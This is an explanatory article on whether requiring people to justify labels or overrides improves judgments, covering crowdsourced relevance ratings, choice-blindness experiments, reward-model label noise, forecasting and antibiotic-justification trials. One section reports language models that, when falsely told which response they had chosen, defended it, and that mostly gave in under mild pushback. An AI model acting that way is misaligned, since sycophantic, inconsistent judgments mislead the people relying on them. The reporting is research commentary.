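In the third version of the search task, one worker rated the page and copied an excerpt. Four reviewers then saw the page with the rating and excerpt, which the instructions attributed to a man called Tom. Each reviewer confirmed or changed the rating and wrote why they agreed or disagreed with Tom.

In one case the searcher wanted to adopt a dog. "Tom" had rated a page "definitely not relevant", but his excerpt described rescue dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer concluded from the excerpt that he had clicked the wrong button, and changed the rating to "definitely relevant".

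The first workers rated 78% of the pages correctly. With all four reviewers, accuracy rose to 96%, because the review corrected 82% of the wrong ratings without making any correct ones wrong. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, about the same as pooling five workers who gave only ratings. A review took experienced workers 26 seconds, so one worker and one reviewer together took about 55 seconds and cost $0.10 per page. Five separate ratings took 135 seconds and cost $0.25.

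The reviewers' task resembles correcting an AI output more than the other annotation tasks do, because the reviewers had an existing answer they could accept. They had to explain their decision even when they agreed with Tom. But every reviewer saw an excerpt and wrote a reason, so the errors may have been found because of Tom's excerpt, the reviewers' own reasons, or simply a second look at the page.

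### Discarding ratings with unusual excerpts

McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to decide which ratings to keep. They expected workers paid by the task to copy the first suitable passage they found, so careful workers would often copy the same one. Their method works as follows:

1. Compare every pair of excerpts for a page and score how similar the texts are, from 0 to 100.
2. Take the highest score and round it down to the nearest ten. This is the cut-off.
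3. Keep a rating only if its excerpt reaches the cut-off with at least one other excerpt.
4. Pool the ratings that remain.

If the two most similar excerpts have a similarity score of 74, the cut-off is 70, so a worker whose excerpt scores 40 or less against every other excerpt loses her vote. In the 2016 experiment, removing such votes raised the accuracy of five pooled workers from 92% to 96%, and from 84% to 91% when there were three levels of relevance.

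When Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a larger set of pages in *Crowd vs. Expert*, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.9% with simple majority voting. The researchers haven't established why, but the method can go wrong if two careless workers paste the same irrelevant text. Their excerpts match perfectly, so the cut-off rises to 100 and honest workers who chose slightly different sentences lose their votes.

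It also depends on the page having a passage that careful workers would agree on. An excerpt about dog adoption shows that a page is relevant to a search for dogs, but no excerpt can show that a page is irrelevant, because the relevant part might be elsewhere. Some workers who had to justify a "not relevant" rating typed "N/A". The researchers considered dropping the requirement for these ratings but kept it, partly because they feared that workers would choose "not relevant" to avoid giving a reason, a risk whenever only some ratings require one.

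### Telling disagreement from error

The 2018 study collected 24,955 ratings of 4,991 pages, all with rationales, so it can't show whether requiring rationales helped. Pooled accuracy was 79.9%, which shows that requiring them doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Accuracy was 92% in 2016, but the pages, topics and sampling were different.

Accuracy was even lower in a side test on 370 of these pages. With the 2016 version of the rationale task, which showed pages from different search topics in random order, the pooled answers of five workers were right only 67.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.1% when workers saw all the pages for one topic before moving to the next. This 10.8-point gain is larger than the six points that rationales had added to pooled accuracy in 2016.

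The researchers then took 200 pages on which most of the crowd disagreed with NIST. Two of them rated the pages without knowing anyone else's ratings, then read the crowd's excerpts to see why people had disagreed. They sided with NIST on only 51.5% of the pages. They attributed 21.5% to mistakes by the NIST assessors, 20% to subjective differences, and the rest to miscellaneous causes. Among the 1,000 crowd ratings of these pages, they found mistakes in 37% and subjective differences in 6%. These are the researchers' judgments on a sample of disputed pages, so they don't give error rates for the whole collection. They do show that some crowd ratings are counted as wrong in an accuracy figure because the experts made a mistake.

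The excerpts helped separate the two kinds of disagreement. One query asked how to identify a Norway spruce. Four workers copied much the same passage about the tree's height, trunk and shoots, but two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant. They differed over how much information was enough. Another query asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, and a worker rated a page definitely relevant because it described the disease. That worker had misunderstood the question, which the label alone wouldn't have revealed.

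Rationales can also expose a right answer given for a bad reason. The researchers judged 27% of the crowd ratings they agreed with to be right by accident, for example because the excerpt came from a different page.

For more subjective labels, people may have different reasons for the same answer without anyone being wrong. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a statement followed from a text and, separately, from an image, and explained each answer. The researchers examined 850 pairs of answers from cases where the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and image. In 234 pairs, the person gave the same label for a similar reason both times. In another 157, the label stayed the same but the reason changed. A dataset that kept only the labels would not distinguish between these two groups.

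### Where the gain came from

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that rationales could improve labels in two ways. Having to find supporting text may make people read more closely. It may also deter careless workers, because finding a plausible excerpt for a random rating takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. Kutlu and colleagues add, however, that some workers may have avoided or abandoned whichever version of the task looked slower, since both paid the same.

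The whole improvement could come from careless workers leaving. Suppose careful workers are right 80% of the time and guessers 50%. If half the ratings come from guessers, accuracy is 65%. If requiring a rationale makes every guesser leave, accuracy rises to 80% even though nobody reads more closely. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the experiment's gain for single workers.

Kutlu and colleagues checked whether the rationale version had simply attracted more experienced workers. Because some data had been lost, they could analyze only 43% of the ratings. In that subset, experienced workers did a similar share of the work in both versions. Experienced workers who gave rationales were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. For newcomers, the figures were 74.7% and 61.5%. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain. But both groups could include careless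 people, and the comparison doesn't show whether requiring rationales made those people careful or drove them away.

Equal pay probably isn't the whole explanation either. In the pilot study, workers earned twice as much for a rating with a rationale, and the trends were essentially the same. The higher pay could have attracted better workers, though, so the pilot doesn't rule out differences in who took part.

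Some evidence fits the idea that requiring rationales removes careless ratings. Kutlu and colleagues pooled the ratings by simple majority vote and by a statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable workers. The statistical method raised accuracy from 84% to 86% without rationales, but accuracy with rationales was 92% under both methods. They take this as a sign that the requirement had already filtered out some poor ratings. *ER-Test* (2022) includes a smaller timing study that also fits this idea. After its researchers removed workers who submitted low-effort responses, the remaining workers agreed no more when they gave rationales (kappa 0.70) than when they gave only labels (0.74). If rationales made conscientious workers read more closely, one might expect them to agree more, though agreement is not a measure of accuracy.

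Requiring a rationale doesn't deter every worker from skipping the task. In the 2018 study, 2,878 ratings, or 11.5%, came with text copied from some other page. The rationales still helped, because a program could detect the copied text, whereas a bare rating from the same worker would have looked like any other.

The evidence that giving reasons helps by prompting closer reading is less direct. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of responses before choosing between them. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text (p = 0.001), while those who went back and forth between the responses disagreed more often. Annotators also picked a reason from a short menu, but the link between their reasons and their agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Asking for a reason could improve judgments if it makes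 people reread and rereading helps, but the study didn't test this.

The 2016 timings are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that experienced workers needed only two more seconds to give a rationale because they were already forming one in their heads. If everyone had been doing that, asking for the rationale shouldn't have raised accuracy by 15 points.

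A better experiment would assign people at random before they saw the task, pay them by the hour, and count everyone who started, including those who quit. It would also need a group who had to copy any two sentences from the page, which would be about as tedious as giving a rationale but wouldn't require people to find evidence. If this group did as well as the people who gave rationales, the improvement would have come from the extra work deterring careless workers.

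### Free text, preferences and safety

Rationales in the worker's own words have a weaker record. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) had people label images, explain their labels where they disagreed with others, and then review one another's explanations. According to Kutlu and colleagues, asking for the explanations did not by itself make the labels more accurate. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked some workers to justify their answers and others to reconsider theirs after reading a counter-argument. This exchange made individual workers more accurate on a difficult language task, but it cost more, and Kutlu and colleagues report that spending the same budget on additional labels produced better results.

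Developers now often ask for free text in preference and safety labeling. For OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers rated the safety of AI responses, ranked them for helpfulness and balance, and justified their rankings in writing "to encourage thoughtful consideration". That was the aim, but it doesn't show that reviewers read the responses more closely.

Researchers may also have to enforce a requirement to explain labels. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators marked private information that AI responses had leaked and chose the response they preferred. After small trial runs, the researchers set a minimum length for explanations, added warnings about contradictory answers, and used a language model to flag vague explanations. Annotators had to commit to their own judgment before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses. They could then revise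 their judgment, so they had a chance to fix oversights without starting from the AI's view.

These recent studies show how researchers collect reasons and how long it takes, but they don't randomly assign people to label with or without a reason and then compare the quality of the labels. The 15-point gain comes from a web search task where workers could copy their evidence from the page and experts had already supplied an answer. It is still unclear whether requiring reasons also improves judgments about which of two chatbot replies is kinder or safer.

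### When there is an answer to accept

Apart from the reviewers who checked Tom's ratings, the workers in the search experiment rated pages from scratch. They had no AI answer to accept, and they had to provide an excerpt whether they chose "relevant" or "not relevant". People who check AI outputs can simply accept them, and Beck and colleagues found that their participants made fewer corrections when they also had to enter the right value.

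## Experiments on whether stated reasons are the real ones

When the shop's reviewer writes that electronics have a 30-day limit, a developer who reads her note will assume that is why she rejected the draft. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can reliably report the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

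In another of their studies, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon", chosen to prompt the answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the pairs doubled how often students gave the intended word, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

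Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering the real one. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. On this account the reviewer's note is probably accurate, because a wrong number is an obvious reason to reject a draft. An annotator who favors whichever response is on the right of the screen will more likely praise its clarity than mention its position. The studies don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected mistakes.

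### Defending a choice they didn't make

The stockings study found the effect of position by comparing choices across a whole group, so it can't show what influenced any one shopper's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

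Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned in a later interview. They explained the swapped choices in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real ones. Some named a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding, so they must have been describing their original choice. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness". Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that others have since replicated it in several domains, and that people sometimes come to like the swapped-in option more.

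But people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer version with color photographs, in which 41 people explained 16 choices, half of them swapped. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, the total rose to 92%, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they hadn't mentioned. In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, the total reached only 72%. Both samples were small, and eight swaps in one session may make people more suspicious than three.

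If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested, but that doesn't make their stated reasons more trustworthy. Ten participants in the first experiment never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Most of the ten thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. A person can therefore write a plausible reason she knows isn't hers, just because there is a text box for one.

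### Swapped choices between AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. They each had to explain ten of their choices in writing. For four of those ten, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The page didn't show the other response, so they couldn't compare the two.

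Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. For 39 of the 50 people, all four swaps went undetected. Wu then had language models sort the explanations by which response they described, and checked the results manually:

| What the explanation described | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original response contained |
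| The swapped-in response | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither one in particular | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

Of the 111 undetected cases where the explanation was specific enough to trace, 62% matched the original choice. Wu suggests that these participants remembered their choice without consciously noticing the change. They may also have written from memory and barely read the page. Either way, a person who fails to notice a swap hasn't necessarily made up a reason to fit it. But a match shows only which response the participant described. Nisbett and Wilson would say that a shopper who praises the fabric of the stockings she really picked still hasn't given the cause of her choice.

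Eleven participants objected to at least one swap. Another nine did not object but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, bringing the total who noticed to 40%. Wu treats the difference between not noticing and not objecting as unimportant for training, because annotation platforms record only what people report.

Many of the choices were probably close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported swaps more often when they had been confident in their choice. A reviewer who knows the 30-day rule would probably object if her screen showed that she had approved the 60-day draft.

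Wu takes the experiment as evidence that preference labels themselves are unstable, but the 91% of swaps that people missed or let pass is not an error rate for labels. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses, and the platform records the click before it asks for a reason.

The swap experiment does indicate how well a reason can expose a wrongly recorded click. In the search-relevance experiment, a reviewer read "Tom's" excerpt about rescue dogs and realized that he had pressed the wrong button. If the 200 swaps had been misclicks or software bugs, someone comparing each explanation with the recorded choice could have spotted at most 87 of them (18 objections and 69 descriptions of the original response). Another 71 explanations would have been too vague to help, and 42 would have supported the wrong record.

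### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how much unreliable labels matter, Wu randomly flipped up to half of the labels in the same dataset and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a small model (86 million parameters). For a larger model (2 billion), the gap halved when 33% were flipped. Yet the small model remained nearly as good at picking the preferred response, with its accuracy falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

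The formula that links preference labels to reward scores predicts much of this. If 90% of people prefer response A, a reward model should score it 2.2 points above the alternative. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), which cuts its lead to about 1.05 points. With enough data, random flips that affect fewer than half the labels shrink the gaps between responses without reversing their order.

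Non-random label flips do more damage than random ones. When Wu flipped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs. When the 30% with the largest gaps were flipped instead, the models disagreed on 23%. If people's choices are least stable when two responses are close, real errors would resemble the small-gap flips.

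Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. Flipping half the labels removes all information about which response is better, so the resulting picks were no better than random. More worryingly, the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more responses to pick from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

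### When explaining changes the judgment

In the swap experiments, people chose first and explained afterwards. Asking for reasons before the choice can change the choice itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams. The jams came from across a *Consumer Reports* ranking by expert tasters, according to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who wrote about their subject correlated with the experts' at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, compared with 0.11 for those who analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons again agreed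 less with expert opinion.

Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then base their judgment on those few instead of the many things they would otherwise take into account.

*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a book extract by two psychologists in The MIT Press Reader, questions how much the jam study shows. Most students tasted all five jams before they explained any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the flavors. In an early version, five students explained their reaction to each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more, though five people are too few to settle the matter. The students' ratings also closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they thought the researchers would check for consistency.

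Agreement with expert tasters is also an odd test of a preference, because a company that wants to know which chatbot reply its users like has no reason to prefer an expert's taste to theirs. But giving reasons can distort people's judgment even by their own standards. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that people who had analyzed their reasons were later less satisfied with their choices. Knowledge seems to protect against this. Giving reasons shifts people's attitudes mainly when they know little about the subject, and Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) reports that it doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way.

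The effect also depends on the task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000), a laboratory study, found that reasoning explicitly made people worse at a task that called for intuition and better at one that called for analysis. A much larger experiment, *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020), confirmed the benefit for analysis. In it, 1,748 people answered four trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. (The answer is second, but many people say first.) People who had to justify each answer scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than people who didn't.

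They also took about 250 seconds to answer the four questions, compared with 77 for people who did the same preparatory writing task but gave no justifications. A short training session on common reasoning errors raised scores just as much, and people who had taken it needed only 82 seconds for the questions. Reviewers would need the training only once but would have to write a reason for every correction, so training could take less time overall to make them more careful, provided that its effect lasts. The experiment tested people only immediately after the training.

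In some tasks, explaining a judgment doesn't affect its accuracy. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) describes an experiment in which people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 training judgments, chosen at random, right after making them. They were less confident in the judgments they explained but no less accurate overall, and a second experiment with a simpler rule gave the same result. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, which the threshold model favors, may therefore do little harm to the judgments themselves. However, the participants had no AI answer to accept, so the experiment doesn't show whether occasional requests for reasons would discourage people from disagreeing with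 one.

Requiring a reason is most likely to worsen a judgment when people must give the reason first, know little about the subject, and are reacting to an overall impression. A new annotator might be in this position when deciding which of two condolence messages is warmer, or which of two jokes is funnier. She may settle on length or vocabulary because she can name them, and then choose accordingly. If she gives her reason only after her choice is recorded, it can't change that choice, though it may affect how she approaches the next one. Having to explain is more likely to help with analytical tasks, such as checking a return limit against a policy.

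### Reasons that an AI wrote

Annotators may also submit reasons that another person or a language model wrote. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. From keystroke records and a program that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up study the same year estimated the share at about 30% among workers who had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Both studies examined summaries rather than reasons for a label. They also date from early in the spread of chatbots, so the current share could be quite different.

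Annotators are probably more tempted to use a chatbot for free text than for a click, especially when a platform rejects short or vague explanations. An annotator who would have written "Good response. I like it" can meet a length requirement by asking a chatbot for three sentences. Wu disabled copy and paste and screened explanations for length and varied vocabulary, but people can still retype what a chatbot wrote.

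An AI can usually argue for either of two responses. In Wu's pilot test, the language model DeepSeek-V3 preferred response B and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. When falsely told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant. Such reversals were rare in the pilot, where the model corrected 99 of 100 false statements about its choice. Wu then tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of responses each, with their earlier choices and reasoning still in the conversation. Nine models accepted at most 1.5% of the false statements, but the other six accepted between 4% and 33%.

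When the earlier turn contained only a choice without reasoning, four of the fifteen models accepted false statements significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly all the false statements. Most models also changed their answers under much milder tampering. When the experimenter stated a model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better, the models typically gave in about 91% of the time. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold to their choices better.

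An annotator who tells a chatbot which response she picked and asks for a justification will probably get one, whatever her real reasons were. The developer then trains on the chatbot's explanation after paying for a human one. If AI explanations are good enough, the developer can generate them directly for less. But a developer who wants to learn what people value is getting a machine's text presented as a person's, and a fluent paragraph may be harder to spot than a vague comment like "Good response. I like it".

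### Reasons that somebody can check

Whether a stated reason is the real one matters little if it points to something other people can verify. "Electronics have a 30-day limit" is a claim about the returns policy, and a colleague can look it up. Even if the reviewer rejected the draft because she disliked its opening line, and spotted the 60-day error only when the text box asked for a reason, the draft is still wrong and the model can still learn the right limit. The same is true if a chatbot found the error for her. But "I rejected it because it felt cold" reports a motive. A colleague can agree that the draft is cold, but can't check whether that is why she rejected it.

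Highlighted passages and copied excerpts are mostly checkable, because a second reader can see whether the marked text is wrong. In the search-relevance experiment, some right answers came with excerpts from a different page, so researchers could tell those answers were accidents without knowing what the workers had been thinking.

A reason can pass this check and still mislead a developer about what people want. One of Wu's participants had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected response for pointing out that only the sun and the moon look brighter. The response did say this, and it is true of Venus, the planet people call the morning star. But a model trained to value such facts would not learn why this participant preferred the first response.

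Developers who train on preferences need to know how much each feature matters to reviewers, and they can't learn this by checking that a stated fault exists. A draft may have a wrong date, a stiff greeting and a missing apology. If reviewers always cite the date because it is the easiest fault to prove, the record will overstate how much dates matter to them. Developers can instead estimate the weight of each feature from many reviewer choices, without asking for reasons.

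Experiments can also test a stated reason, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they found effects that people failed to report. The shop could correct the return limit, change nothing else, and show the draft to the reviewer again among other drafts. If she now accepts it, the limit was probably what mattered. If she rejects it again, her reason was at best incomplete. An AI system can produce the altered draft in seconds, so most of the added work is the second judgment, which the shop needs only for a sample.

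Even an insincere reason can be useful to an auditor. Suppose a loan officer overrides an AI approval and cites a missed payment. The auditor can confirm that the applicant missed the payment, but can't see whether the officer would have overlooked it for somebody else. The auditor can, however, use the written reason to choose which files to compare. If other applicants with the same missed payment got their loans, the officer has to explain the difference.

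## Experiments that make overriding a recommendation cost more

Typing a reason takes effort, so the threshold model predicts that reviewers who must give one will make fewer corrections, and that some of the corrections they drop will be good ones. Several experiments have tested this by making recommendations harder to reject, though most added a burden other than asking for a reason.

### Typing in the right number

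The experiment by Beck and colleagues most closely resembles everyday checking of AI outputs. They recruited 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) Participants marked each statement correct or incorrect. About half the participants, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a statement incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

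The researchers made the first three statements either all right or all wrong to test whether a first impression of the AI would last, and it didn't. They measured performance only on the other seven tables, where four statements were wrong and three were right.

People who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections than people who only had to click. They left more wrong figures uncorrected but changed fewer right ones. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for those who only clicked (p = 0.028). In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, they still made fewer corrections and changed fewer right figures, but their accuracy was no different.

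By the measure most organizations would look at first, the extra work made people slightly better at checking or made no difference. The paper's abstract reports only that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong figures. Both findings are true, but anyone who reads only the abstract will conclude that the requirement made people worse at checking.

Accuracy can rise while people miss more errors only if overcorrection falls by more than enough to make up for it. With four wrong statements and three right ones,

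accuracy = 1 − (4*u* + 3*o*)/7,

where *u* is undercorrection and *o* is overcorrection. If *u* rises by 3 percentage points and *o* falls by 9, accuracy rises by about 2 points. Those two changes are invented, but they fit the raw result, and they show how much depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong in four of the seven cases that counted, and few organizations would use a system that bad. The table applies the same two changes to 1,000 outputs, again treating a missed error as five times as bad as a spoiled output.

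| | 4 in 7 outputs wrong | 1 in 10 outputs wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra errors missed | 17 | 3 |
| Fewer right outputs spoiled | 39 | 81 |
| Change in accuracy | +2 points | +8 points |
| Change in total loss | 47 more | 66 less |

The same change in behavior helps when the AI is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong. But reviewers might not change their behavior by the same amount in both cases. People who have learned that a system is right nine times in ten may rarely change its correct outputs to wrong ones even without the requirement, so it would have fewer of these errors to prevent.

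The extra work in this experiment was entering a corrected value. Someone who had found the right number in the table could do that in a few seconds, but someone who only suspected a mistake had nothing to enter. This may be why people changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones. Someone with only a hunch could more easily fill in a box asking for a reason, by writing "this looks too low."

Participants caught 82% of the figures with a misspelled or made-up number and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. With these errors, a participant might sense a problem without being able to supply the right value. The requirement could therefore have suppressed these corrections most, but Beck and colleagues don't break down its effect by type of error.

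Half of the participants could also win £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. This bonus had no clear effect, unlike the higher pay in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small, or that people were already doing their best. Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than their age or sex. Those who liked AI left more wrong figures in place, so a company may gain as much from choosing its reviewers carefully as from redesigning their screen.

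Beck and colleagues recommend that organizations that don't want to lose corrections have one group judge whether each output is right and a second group repair the outputs the first group flagged. Judging then takes the same effort whichever answer a person gives. The shop could collect reasons the same way, with its reviewer rejecting drafts in one click and a colleague writing down what was wrong. The colleague could look up facts such as the return limit, but couldn't know what the reviewer was thinking.

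The researchers leave open whether loan officers would behave like their participants if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required a written justification. They also note that ten tables may be too few to show what happens once people tire of the extra work.

### Forecasters who have to record a reason

Companies that forecast sales faced this problem long before chatbots. A statistical program predicts next month's demand from past sales, and a person can change the prediction. The person often has information the program lacks, such as the date of a promotion. Research in the 1990s found that people changed forecasts that were already reliable, and when a special event did call for a change, they ignored the program's figure instead of adjusting it.

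Paul Goodwin, a British management scientist, tested three remedies in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). The first made the program's forecast the default, so people had to explicitly request a change. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third asked them for the size of the adjustment, such as "plus 50", instead of a new forecast. The first two led people to make better use of the program's forecasts and made the final forecasts more accurate. The third worked less well.

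This is the clearest experimental result in favor of a one-sided reason requirement, and it comes from a task where people had information the system lacked. The requirement probably suppressed little of that information, because good changes were easy to explain. A forecaster who knows about a promotion can write "promotion", while one who just feels that the number is low has to come up with a reason. The effort *c* was therefore small when a change was justified and larger when it wasn't. In AP's example, the job interviewer's best judgments are the hardest to explain, so *c* is larger when a change is justified.

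Requesting a change explicitly also improved accuracy, even though people didn't have to give a reason. Some of the benefit of requiring a reason may therefore come from the extra step rather than the reason itself. A company that only wants fewer careless changes could use a confirmation button, but it would have no record of why people made the remaining changes.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, described what happens when changes are easy. Forecasters at four companies based in Britain had changed 75% of the more than 60,000 forecasts examined. At a food manufacturer the figure was 91%. Many changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show that they were still doing their job. The small changes hardly improved accuracy and sometimes made it worse, while the large ones tended to help. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will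 notice if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have good information.

Fear of a manager works here much as *c* does in the threshold model. It seems to have filtered out the right changes, but it didn't filter out optimism. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward changes moved the forecast in the wrong direction. All the changes together reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Keeping only the downward changes would have reduced it by more than 20 points.

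Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters not to change anything without "an explicit, recorded reason". Their own observations suggest that this won't always stop a bad change, because people readily explain every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. A forecaster might say that customers stocked up ahead of a price rise, but didn't before the previous one because interest rates were high. For someone who can always find a reason, *c* is close to zero, so the requirement filters out very little.

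Companies may also think they are recording reasons when they aren't. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their changes. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did it effectively.

Upward changes at the retailer raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the researchers found that its forecasters often weren't trying to predict likely sales. They raised the figures on purpose, to estimate how much stock would be enough for all but the most extreme demand. A note such as "to avoid running out" would have explained this. Without such notes, anyone who used the changes to improve the statistical program would have taught it to predict too much.

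### Doctors who have to justify an antibiotic

The best-known trial of requiring a reason comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds, although most are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't affect. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested several ways of changing this in 47 practices. One required clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic against the guidelines to write a justification, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record.

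In practices with this requirement, the share of such visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%. We can attribute only the difference between the two falls to the requirement, which is 18.0 − 11.0 = 7.0 percentage points. That is still a large effect, but a clinic that only compared its own rates before and after would have estimated one more than twice as large.

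The researchers had first tried out the requirement in a single Chicago clinic. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) describe in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* how it worked there:

1. A clinician entered a diagnosis such as a common cold and began to prescribe an antibiotic.
2. An alert summarized the guideline for that diagnosis and asked for a justification in free text.
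3. The alert warned that the justification would appear in the patient's record.
4. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given."
5. If the clinician canceled the prescription, nothing appeared in the record.

The requirement never blocked a prescription. A clinician in a hurry could ignore the box and accept an embarrassing line in the record. The alert didn't appear for patients whose records listed certain chronic conditions, such as heart failure or serious lung disease, because the guidelines didn't apply to them. Clinicians therefore didn't have to explain exceptions that were already in their patients' records.

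In this pilot, the requirement had no measurable effect. Among the 28 clinicians, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% whether or not they had to justify it. The odds ratio for the requirement was 0.98, where 1 means no effect. The rate also fell, from 12.3% to 3.4%, among the four clinicians who received no intervention. Persell and colleagues suggest that clinicians prescribed fewer antibiotics because they knew researchers were watching or because colleagues in the same clinic influenced one another. Rates this low also leave little room for an intervention to reduce them further.

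The pilot doesn't contradict the larger trial, because it was too small to estimate the effect precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 2.29, so the requirement could have more than halved the odds of a prescription or more than doubled them. The larger trial randomly assigned whole clinics instead of individual clinicians, which made it harder for one group to influence another. But the pilot suggests that knowing about a study and completing a short training module on the guidelines can change behavior as much as a text box can.

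The larger trial stopped its interventions after 18 months, and researchers looked at prescribing again a year later. The figures come from USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, which puts the rates at the end of the trial slightly higher than the 2016 paper for the justification group:

| Share of visits with an inappropriate antibiotic | End of trial | A year later |
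| --- | --- | --- |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control | about 14% | about 12% |

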